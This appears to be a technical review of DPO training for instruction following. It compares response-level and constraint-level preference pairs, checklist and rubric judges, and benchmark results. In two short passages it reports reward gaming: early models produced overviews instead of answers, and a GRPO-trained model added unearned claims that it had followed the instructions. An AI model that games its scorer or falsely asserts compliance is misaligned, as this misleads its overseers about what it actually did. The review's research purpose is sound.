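# Constraint-level and response-level preference pairs in DPO training for instruction following

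## What one verdict per response tells the model, and what it hides

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of an instruction, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a model of human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. Much of the work on making models follow instructions more exactly now uses DPO or a closely related method.

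The instructions in that work usually contain several requirements. A hotel manager might ask for a reply to a guest's complaint and require it to stay under 150 words, keep a formal tone, offer a refund, address the guest by name, end with the hotel's telephone number and contain no exclamation marks. Each requirement that can be checked separately is a constraint. The word limit is a hard constraint because code can check it, while tone is a soft constraint because a person or another model has to judge it. The judge is the person, model or code that decides whether a response satisfies a constraint, and a perfect response is one that satisfies every constraint.

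Models often fall short of that, and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that performance declines as the number of instructions in a prompt grows. So the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair will often each satisfy some constraints and break others. In a response-level pair, each response gets a single overall verdict, so the model never receives the information about which constraints each response met. Between 2024 and 2026, a series of papers tried to restore some of that information. How much this could help depends on what the DPO loss does with a single label.

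### The loss and its gradient

The instruction is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for instruction $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen, and is normally the model from which training starts. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

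RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the reference. As Rafailov and colleagues show, one can write the best policy for any reward function in closed form, and then solve that expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum that nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the instruction, though, and the usual model of preferences needs only a difference of rewards. That is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same instruction, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Fitting the policy to the labels then means minimising,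 on average over the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference to produce the response, and negative when it has become less likely. No separate reward model exists; the log-ratio (the difference between the two logarithms) does that job. For one pair the gradient is

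$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a single number for the whole pair, and it is large when the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +4 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6 and the sigmoid is 0.27. If the log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.73. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a sigmoid of one half, whether the chosen response satisfied one more constraint than the rejected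 one or six more.

The bracket matters more for instructions with many constraints. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is a sum over them:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The factor in front multiplies every term of that sum equally. If the chosen reply to the hotel guest offers the refund but also contains a forbidden exclamation mark, the update promotes both with the same multiplier. Neither the label nor the loss identifies which tokens led to the verdict.

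Response-level training can still work. If two responses open with the same words, the gradients for that shared opening cancel because the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the pair trains the model only from the first difference onward. Over thousands of pairs, a token pattern that appears more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones will on balance lose probability, even though no single pair isolates it. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely in absolute terms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant, Cal-DPO, with an extra term meant to stop the likelihood of chosen responses from falling.

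### Six constraints, two responses

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, set out the difficulty with an example of six constraints, which they label A to F. With the hotel manager's requirements filled in by way of illustration, it looks like this:

| Constraint | Response 1 | Response 2 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 150 words | satisfies | fails | 1 |
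| B: formal tone | satisfies | fails | 1 |
| C: offers a refund | satisfies | fails | 1 |
| D: addresses the guest by name | satisfies | satisfies | neither |
| E: ends with the telephone number | fails | satisfies | 2 |
| F: no exclamation marks | fails | satisfies | 2 |

A common way to choose the winner is to count the constraints each response satisfies. Response 1 satisfies four and Response 2 satisfies three, so Response 1 becomes the chosen response. DPO then raises the probability of Response 1 and lowers that of Response 2. This pushes the model in the right direction on A, B and C, but in the wrong direction on E and F, because Response 1 leaves out the telephone number and breaks the rule on exclamation marks, while Response 2 gets both right. Huang and colleagues describe the risk that the model will learn to avoid satisfying E and F.

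The count also understates how different the responses are. In the 4-to-3 pair, the totals differ by one, but the constraint gap, the number of constraints on which one response succeeds and the other fails, is five. In the extreme case, one response satisfies A, B and C and the other satisfies D, E and F. A counting rule scores this 3 to 3, finds no winner and discards the pair, although it shows the model one success and one failure on each of the six constraints. Extending DPO to handle ties, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does, would keep the pair in the data. But it would also teach the model that the two responses are equally good, when they are equal only in total and differ on every constraint.

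In data from Huang and colleagues, counting goes wrong for a minority of pairs, but not a negligible one. They sampled five responses to each of 5,000 queries from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They report that 63% of the pairs built directly from these samples were dominated pairs, meaning pairs in which the chosen response is at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint. That would leave 37% in which the rejected response is better on at least one constraint. However, their table also gives a figure of 77% for cases with any score gap at all. If both figures are shares of the same queries, then about 82% of the pairs that counting could use were dominated and 18% were misleading.

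Even a conflicting pair carries some correct information, because the response that wins the count is better on more constraints than it is worse on. More data would average out random errors, but the errors may be systematic. For example, a long letter tends to satisfy every demand about content but break the word limit. If most constraints in a dataset concern content, the long letter will repeatedly win the count, and those pairs will favor the response that breaks the word limit. More data of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

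One remedy is to accept only perfect responses as chosen. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built DPO pairs this way, matching a completion that satisfied all constraints with one that failed at least one. The chosen response in each pair therefore satisfies every constraint the rejected one does, plus at least one more. But perfect responses are scarce. With up to five constraints per prompt, the share of fully correct completions ranged from 6% to 26% across the five models they sampled. In the data of Huang and colleagues, direct sampling produced a pair with a perfect chosen response in 59% of cases when the instruction had fewer than five constraints and in 23% when it had five or more. Requiring a perfect chosen response also ensures only that the label favors the right response. If the rejected letter failed on tone alone, the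 label still doesn't identify tone as the reason.

### Scores, pairs and weights

Feedback can be made more detailed at three points between the judge and the gradient, and the literature calls all three "fine-grained."

A judge can rule on constraints A to F separately instead of giving each letter a single grade. This constraint-level scoring yields twelve verdicts for the two letters. On its own it changes little in training, because someone still has to turn the verdicts into a preference pair, and if they add them up, they get the same 4-to-3 label again. Yes-or-no verdicts are also a simplification. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well judges rule on single constraints, also allows "partial" for a constraint that a response satisfies incompletely.

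A researcher can also change the pair. If an editor adds the telephone number to Response 1 and changes nothing else, the edited letter and the original differ only on E, so the label can only be about E. Rewriting the instruction so that the label becomes true of every constraint has a similar effect. Both methods produce constraint-level pairs. The loss is still the ordinary DPO loss with one multiplier per pair, but the two texts now differ on constraints the researcher has identified.

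The remaining option is to keep the pair and change the weights inside the loss. Some tokens can be given more weight than others, so that training reinforces the forbidden exclamation mark in a chosen response little or not at all. Other variants adjust the whole pair. ODPO, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, requires a wider reward gap where the preference is stronger. A pair that one response won 6 to 0 would then count for more than our 4-to-3 pair. This better reflects the strength of each preference, but our pair would still train the model in the wrong direction on E and F.

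Papers are hard to compare because they use "fine-grained" for different things. Huang and colleagues' "fine-grained evaluations" are the judge's rulings on each constraint. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for token-level losses, and also for its own procedure of checking each constraint with separate code. A claim that finer feedback improves DPO could therefore be about the scores, the pairs or the weights in the loss, and each needs its own test. A test of finer scores should change only the judging and keep the same method of building pairs. A test of finer pairs should use the same judge and the same number of pairs in both conditions. A test of the weights should train on identical data with two different losses. An experiment that changes several of these at once may well produce a better model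 without showing which change was responsible.

### From Fine-Grained RLHF to a taxonomy of granularity

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) introduced a version of this idea, called Fine-Grained RLHF, in June 2023, a month after the DPO paper. The method used reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. It made rewards denser by giving one after each segment of text instead of only at the end, and it divided them by category, with a separate reward model for each kind of error.

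Their better-controlled experiment tested toxic language. GPT-2 large, a small model by present standards, completed prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. The same toxicity classifier supplied the reward in both conditions, scoring either the finished output or the change in toxicity after each sentence. Sentence-by-sentence rewards lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and the text was also more fluent. Since the classifier was the same, the difference must come from more frequent feedback, at least on this task, which involves only one kind of error.

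The other experiment comes closer to instructions with several constraints. Annotators marked three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages by sub-sentence, false or unverifiable claims by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole. Training against three reward models did better on each kind of error than training against one overall preference model. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred the model trained against three reward models in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, and called the remaining 45% ties. On the 200 test examples, that is 61 wins to 49. If annotators had no overall preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for gains on the three kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence for any gain in overall quality.

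Wu and colleagues also provide evidence on both problems in the A-to-F example. The first is that an overall verdict is hard to predict. Their reward model for completeness picked the right answer of two in 70.9% of cases, while their model for overall preference did so in only 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The second is that requirements can conflict. When they removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 words, the completeness score almost tripled and relevance fell by half. When requirements conflict this consistently, a count of successes would err in the same direction every time. Separate rewards do not remove the conflict, but they require somebody to choose weights, which in this case were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

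By 2025 finer feedback had become a standard category in the DPO literature. Liu and colleagues sort preference data by quality, type of feedback and granularity, and they divide granularity into token, step, sentence and turn levels. They place the original DPO at the "sentence level", although it compares whole responses. They have no level for constraints, and they list two methods that bear directly on constraints under pair-wise feedback. These are IOPO, which learns preferences between instructions as well as between responses, and BMC, which ties the two responses of a pair more closely together.

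Constraints fit badly into that scheme because tokens, steps, sentences and turns all divide a text or a conversation by position, while a constraint may have no position. The exclamation mark sits on one token, but a letter of 180 words breaks a 150-word limit as a whole, and a formal tone is spread across all of it. The positional levels still share the failure in the A-to-F example. According to the survey, a correct turn inside a rejected conversation may count as incorrect in multi-turn training, as happens to E and F in Response 2.

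Li and colleagues make a distinction that the survey lacks, between instruction-level and constraint-level optimisation. Instruction-level optimisation pairs responses that pass a check of the whole instruction with responses that fail it. Constraint-level optimisation either corrects only the violated parts of a response or alters single constraints in the instruction. Both kinds of constraint-level method change the pair. Li and colleagues discuss token-level losses separately.

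### Benchmarks, and two ways of counting success

Seven benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts and 25 types of hard constraint, all of which short programs can check.
- Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new types of hard constraint, after finding that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25; leading models scored below 50% on it at its release in 2025.
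- Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations of three turns, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) gives its size as 4,501 dialogues in eight languages.
- SysBench, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, tests whether models keep to a system message, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation begins; it has 500 of them with five user turns each, and a model acts as judge.
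- CFBench, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, consists of 1,000 Chinese instructions with 4.24 constraints each on average, and GPT-4o judges every constraint against a checklist.
- *FollowBench* (2023) adds constraints to a task one at a time, so that the same task exists in versions with one to five of them, hard and soft.
- ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and varies how constraints combine, for instance all at once, in sequence, or depending on a condition.

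Most of these come with two main scores. Take $m$ instructions, let instruction $i$ have $n_i$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint $j$ and 0 if it fails. In the definitions of Zhang and colleagues,

$$\text{constraint accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{instruction accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

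Papers often abbreviate constraint accuracy and instruction accuracy as CSR and ISR. IFEval's names are easy to confuse with these. Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction", so their "instruction-level" accuracy is constraint accuracy, pooled over all constraints, and their "prompt-level" accuracy is instruction accuracy.

The scores diverge because the second formula takes a product, so one failed constraint fails the whole instruction, and more constraints mean more chances to fail. If a model satisfied each constraint independently with probability 0.9, it would complete 90% of instructions with one constraint and 59% of those with five. Real results are close to this pattern. On the whole of CFBench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has a constraint accuracy of 0.908. With an average of 4.24 constraints per instruction, the same calculation gives an instruction accuracy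 of 0.66, and the measured value is 0.699. On the harder half of the benchmark, the model's constraint accuracy is 0.856 and its instruction accuracy is 0.524.

Instruction accuracy also depends on how the failures are distributed across instructions. If a model fails two of eight constraints, spread over two instructions of four each, its constraint accuracy is 75%. Its instruction accuracy is 50% if both failures are in the same instruction, and zero if there is one in each. So the two scores can rank models differently. On the hard half of CFBench, GPT-4o scores slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on constraint accuracy (0.816 to 0.814) but lower on instruction accuracy (0.438 to 0.462).

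The ranking of training methods can also depend on which accuracy is reported. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and tested it on IFBench. AutoIF, a rival method in which a model writes code to check responses, had higher constraint accuracy (35.2% against 34.6%), but the version of their own method trained on IFEval data had higher instruction accuracy (32.0% against 31.3%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same reversal. The differences are tiny, about two instructions out of 294 in each case. The choice of metric also matters when building preference pairs. A pair that prefers a response meeting four of six constraints to one meeting three rewards a model for satisfying one more constraint, but that improvement doesn't raise instruction accuracy, which requires all six.

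Both scores, like a plain count, treat all constraints as equally important. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a third measure, which gives a response zero if it misses any primary requirement. If the telephone number were a primary requirement for the hotel manager, Response 1 would score zero even though it meets more constraints.

Comparing numbers across papers takes even more caution. SysBench reports a session stability rate (SSR), the share of turns a model gets through from the start of a conversation before its first failure, but FollowBench uses SSR to mean "soft satisfaction rate". On Multi-IF, *VerIF* (2025) gives the score for the third turn alone, while Huang and colleagues average four accuracies at each turn and use only the English and Chinese parts. Reported scores can differ even for the same model on the same metric. Qin and colleagues put the instruction accuracy of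 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SysBench at 46.9%, and Huang and colleagues put it at 55.87%. This nine-point gap is about twice the 4.6-point improvement over DPO that Huang and colleagues report on the same measure.

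## Scoring each constraint but still comparing whole responses

Developers can build DPO data without looking at constraints. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a typical recipe. The developers had another model give each candidate response a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because length can bias the comparison.

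The smallest step toward finer feedback is to change only how responses are scored. Each constraint gets its own score, a formula combines these scores into a total for each response, and the totals determine which response is labeled as preferred in an ordinary response-level pair.

### Checklists written from failures

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) score responses against a separate checklist for each instruction. Each checklist consists of yes-or-no questions about a response, and they define a response as acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although the training step is ordinary DPO.

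They tried two ways of writing the questions. The direct way is to ask a model to extract them from the instruction. In the candidate-based way, four models of different sizes first answer the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. Direct checklists tend to repeat the instruction, while candidate-based ones can include requirements it doesn't state, because weak responses can reveal them. If one draft of the hotel manager's letter thanked the guest for the complaint but never apologised, the checklist might gain an item about apologising. A checklist item is therefore sometimes broader than a constraint in the instruction.

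When Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two kinds of list by hand on 50 instructions, they preferred the candidate-based list in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. On 500 instructions, GPT-4o rated the candidate-based list better 51% of the time and the direct one 41%. For comprehensiveness, however, the human raters favored the candidate-based lists, while GPT-4o rated the direct ones higher.

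Every checklist also contains one general item, given the maximum weight, on whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because some early models had learned to produce an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The dataset covers 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

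### From item scores to a pair

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. For every checklist item, the 72B model gives each response a score from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the item's score. If a short program can check the item exactly, the program's verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the researchers average it with the judge's score. With $s_k(y)$ as the score of response $y$ on item $k$ and $w_k$ as the item's weight, the total is

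$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The response with the higher total becomes the chosen one. Before training, Viswanathan and colleagues keep only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, $\max_k |s_k(y_1) - s_k(y_2)|$.

This filter uses the scores on single items, but the label depends on the overall score, so the preferred response can be the one that did worse on the item that got the pair through the filter. Suppose a checklist for the hotel letter has five items of equal weight. The first letter scores 90 on four of them and 0 on the telephone number. The second scores 60 on those four and 95 on the telephone number. The overall scores are 72 and 67, so the first letter is preferred. The pair passes the filter because of the 95-point difference on the telephone number, and DPO then trains the model toward the letter that leaves the number out.

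The choice of filter also mattered little. In an ablation, the researchers compared the filter with one that ranked pairs by the difference between the two responses' total scores. When the filters discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the models performed almost identically on FollowBench and on InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions that reports the share of requirements met. Discarding 90% hurt performance badly under either filter. The researchers attribute the method's success to the scores rather than the choice of filter. Neither filter changes a response or a label, so the ablation tests pair selection and doesn't show whether constraint-level pairs would have helped.

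### Gains over reward models and over a single verdict

The baselines used different scorers, but the same source of instructions and nearly the same DPO settings. Skywork and ArmoRM are ready-made reward models of the kind used in RLHF. In the UltraFeedback condition, the 72B judge rated four general qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers averaged the ratings. In the "overall judge" condition, the same 72B model scored the whole response 25 times, using nearly the same prompt as in RLCF but without a checklist.

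| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, instruction accuracy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| overall judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| checklist (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

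The IFEval score here is the average of its four accuracies, and the last two columns are win rates in general conversation. The 72.6 for UltraFeedback is doubtful, because the five scores it should be calculated from average 70.1. Checklist feedback is the only source that improved on the untrained model in every column. Skywork did better in general conversation but made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

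The comparison with the overall judge is the most informative about granularity, because the judging model is the same. Scoring by checklist instead of by a single number raised scores by 3.4 points on IFEval, 8.0 on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. But the checklist condition also had the advantage of using programs, and its checklists drew on sample responses that the overall judge was not given. Ablations roughly show how much each contributed. Without the programs, the FollowBench score was 73.8, still 3.5 points above the overall judge. With direct checklists, which contain only what a model can extract from the instruction, the scores were 76.9 on IFEval, 84.3 on InFoBench and 72.8 on FollowBench. Direct checklists therefore kept half of the advantage over the overall judge on IFEval and FollowBench, and all of it on InFoBench.

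Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their models varied from run to run on IFEval, where the gain over the untrained model is only 1.3 points. *PaTaRM* (2025), from another group, reports 76.5 instead of 77.3 for the same untrained model and describes the gains from DPO with checklists as stable but modest. The breakdown by constraint type also looks noisy. On FollowBench's content constraints, which narrow what an answer may cover, RLCF raised accuracy from 60.0 to 66.4, but without the programs accuracy fell to 55.2. The programs check only syntax and format, yet accuracy on format constraints was higher without them.

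Viswanathan and colleagues report that the method also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when trained off-policy, on responses that the model being trained had not generated.

### A list of criteria without separate verdicts

A judge can also read a list of criteria and then give one verdict on the pair. Rubric-RM, the scorer in *OpenRubrics* (2025), uses one model to write the criteria and another to compare the two responses against them. DPO on its labels brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 79.5 on IFEval and 83.0 on InFoBench, compared with the 78.6 and 84.1 that Viswanathan and colleagues had reported for checklists. Rubric-ARM, a successor from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reached 80.4 and 83.7. A judge may therefore benefit considerably from seeing the criteria, even if it never scores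 them separately. This evidence is weak because the scorers also differ in many other ways.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, return to separate verdicts. Their scorer, ReVeR, derives its criteria from the instruction alone, and it can run Python code to count words or letters. They object to candidate-based criteria because a list built from differences between responses may miss a requirement that all the responses satisfy or all of them violate. They also replace the weighted average. Let $H$ be the set of mandatory requirements, each scored 0 or 1, and $P$ the set of graded qualities, each scored from 0 to 100. The total is

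$$S(y) = \sum_{i \in H} s_i(y) + \frac{1}{101\,|P|}\sum_{j \in P} s_j(y)$$

The second term is always below 1, so graded qualities only break ties between responses that meet the same number of mandatory requirements. An elegant tone can't make up for a missing telephone number, as it could in a weighted average, but meeting two other mandatory requirements that the competing response misses still could.

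To train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and Wang sampled eight responses per instruction and paired the best with the worst. The average over their benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 57.9 with ReVeR, compared with 55.1 with Rubric-RM and 55.5 with Rubric-ARM. On MulDimIF, another test of instructions with constraints, accuracy rose from 51.7 to 58.7 with ReVeR, compared with 54.3 with Rubric-RM and 54.4 with Rubric-ARM. ReVeR's judge has 4 billion parameters, while the other two have 8 billion. But it both judges each constraint separately and runs code, so these results don't show which of the two helped.

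### The best and worst of ten responses

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, use a simpler total and more samples. IF-CRITIC is a 14-billion-parameter judge that checks a response against a whole list of constraints in one pass; its developers trained it partly on pairs of critiques that differ only in the disputed verdicts. For a response with $n$ constraints, where $j_k$ is 1 if the judge finds constraint $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward is the plain share of constraints met:

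$$r(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

The researchers took instructions from real applications and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 add constraints, including conditional ones and ones that depend on a sequence of steps. This produced 18,500 training instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote ten responses per instruction, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards formed the DPO pair.

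They repeated the training with three reward sources: IF-CRITIC; QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that also judges constraints; and a newer, smaller Skywork reward model, which gives each response a single score without judging individual constraints. The table gives the third-turn score on Multi-IF and instruction accuracy on CFBench and SysBench, all in percent. It also includes GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each instruction, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and discourages the rest.

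| Training and reward source | Qwen: Multi-IF | Qwen: CFBench | Qwen: SysBench | Llama: Multi-IF | Llama: CFBench | Llama: SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 51.41 | 46 | 35.72 | 56.84 | 32 | 37.32 |
| DPO, Skywork | 53.15 | 53 | 38.60 | 60.59 | 38 | 47.53 |
| DPO, QwQ-32B | 56.82 | 50 | 41.32 | 62.97 | 41 | 46.97 |
| DPO, IF-CRITIC | 57.73 | 52 | 44.84 | 64.13 | 41 | 49.04 |
| GRPO, Skywork | 51.90 | 50 | 44.48 | 58.59 | 42 | 59.96 |
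| GRPO, QwQ-32B | 52.60 | 54 | 59.28 | 64.40 | 44 | 62.32 |
| GRPO, IF-CRITIC | 58.76 | 59 | 66.80 | 65.05 | 50 | 66.40 |

For Qwen on SysBench, the DPO gains follow the expected order. The scalar reward model adds 2.9 points, QwQ-32B adds 5.6 and IF-CRITIC adds 9.1. With Llama, however, the scalar model adds 10.2 points, slightly more than QwQ-32B and close to IF-CRITIC's 11.7. The scalar model also scores marginally higher than IF-CRITIC (28.22 to 28.15) on the share of turns that Llama completes before its first failure.

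The sources also don't differ clearly on CFBench. With Qwen, the scalar model has the highest instruction accuracy, and it ties with IF-CRITIC at 63% on the measure that prioritizes primary requirements. IF-CRITIC leads on constraint accuracy by one point, 83% to 82%. On a benchmark of 1,000 instructions, one-point differences like these could easily be chance. Constraint scores have a more consistent advantage on Multi-IF, where code checks every constraint. There, both judges that scored constraints beat the scalar model by at least two points for both Qwen and Llama.

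The absolute SysBench scores are not reliable outside this experiment, because untrained Llama scores 37.32 here, well below the scores reported for it by Qin and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, which also conflict with each other.

The three sources also differ in accuracy, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of detail. When Wen and colleagues paired a response that met every constraint with one that did not, the Skywork model ranked the right one higher in only 57% to 71% of cases, depending on the dataset. IF-CRITIC was also more accurate than QwQ-32B at judging single constraints. Both give equally detailed verdicts, so detail cannot explain the 3.5-point difference between them for Qwen on SysBench, and accuracy is the most likely cause. Skywork and QwQ-32B differ in level of detail, but also in accuracy, size and training. A cleaner test would have used IF-CRITIC or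 QwQ-32B to give each response one overall score, then built pairs from those scores. The overall-judge condition in the checklist experiment comes close to this test but uses a different judge.

A scorer that predicts preferences more accurately can still produce a weaker model. In tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, Skywork and ArmoRM matched human preferences on the RewardBench benchmark better overall than checklist scores did, but the models trained with them followed instructions less well. Liu and Wang found a smaller discrepancy between two versions of ReVeR. The version with higher preference accuracy (69.1% against 68.1%) led to a slightly weaker DPO model (57.4 against 57.9).

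### The same scores without pairs

When trained with GRPO on IF-CRITIC's scores, Qwen reached 66.80 on SysBench, 22 points above its DPO result and about level with the untrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (66.44). Llama reached 66.40 with GRPO, compared with 49.04 with DPO. Both methods use the same judge, so the pairs limit how much DPO learns from the judge's scores, at least on this benchmark. DPO trains on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set of ten, sampled once from the untrained model, whereas GRPO uses every response's score and keeps sampling as the model improves.

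The comparison isn't controlled, because GRPO sampled 32 responses per instruction at each step and the researchers chose among its checkpoints by their IFEval scores. GRPO's advantage also isn't universal. On the third turn of Multi-IF, IF-CRITIC gains only about one point from the switch to GRPO, while Qwen with QwQ-32B drops from 56.82 to 52.60. Liu and Wang found no overall advantage for GRPO with ReVeR, where its best average was 57.4, compared with 57.9 for DPO.

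A scorer's weaknesses also do more harm under GRPO. When Llama was trained with QwQ-32B's scores, its output collapsed into repetitive, meaningless text after 300 steps. Training with the Skywork model's scores led to much longer responses, which Wen and colleagues suspect reflects a bias toward length. When Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM as the reward, 56 of the trained model's 541 IFEval responses ended with a statement that the instructions had been followed, compared with one from the untrained model. The trained model's IFEval average also fell from 77.0 to 73.8. The same scorer had produced a modest improvement under DPO.

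### What a better total does to a pair

With enough samples, better total scores can remove some of the conflicts in the A-to-F example without changing how pairs are built. Suppose one response in ten is perfect and the samples are independent. Two samples then include at least one perfect response 19% of the time, and ten samples do so 65% of the time. An accurate share-of-constraints score ranks a perfect response first, so pairing it with the lowest-scoring response gives a dominated pair whenever that response breaks a constraint. Real samples tend to fail on the same difficult constraints, which would lower the 65% figure, but taking more samples would still raise the chance of getting a perfect response. The checklist experiment, with two responses per instruction, therefore leaves more room for conflicting pairs than the IF-CRITIC experiment, with ten.

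Even when the total score is better, a preference pair doesn't show the model which differences made one response win. The best and worst of ten letters are likely to differ on several constraints, and also in wording, length and structure. Checklist scoring still gained 5 points on FollowBench over the same judge's overall score, without changing the loss or the response-level format. Constraint-level pairs therefore need to beat a baseline of response-level pairs chosen by an equally good constraint-level scorer.

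## Pairs that differ only where a constraint was broken

Even with accurate scores for each constraint, the best and worst of ten letters to the hotel guest will differ in many ways that no constraint covers. One may open with thanks and the other with an apology, or only one may explain what went wrong with the room. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which a model is told to write a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". If the model answers twice, it may retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and then *Hansel and Gretel*. If only one story ends as required, the label depends on a single sentence, although the texts differ almost everywhere.

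### What else the label rewards

DPO raises the probability of one whole story and lowers that of the other. An edited pair works differently. Suppose the two responses share an opening $p$ and an ending $s$, and between them the chosen response has passage $a$ where the rejected one has passage $b$. The bracket in the DPO gradient then becomes

$$\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x,p)\big] + \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x,p,a) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x,p,b)\big]$$

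The opening cancels exactly, and the left-hand bracket covers only the edited passage. The right-hand bracket covers the ending, where the words are the same but the preceding text differs, so it stays small if the edit has little influence on what follows. With two different fairy tales, almost nothing cancels, and the update shifts probability from one tale to the other with the same multiplier it applies to the final sentence.

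As with misleading labels, the lasting harm comes from differences that consistently correlate with which response is preferred. If two stories are equally likely to reach the required ending, the training updates toward and away from each will roughly cancel over many pairs. But if shorter stories reach it more often, the model will learn to write shorter stories.

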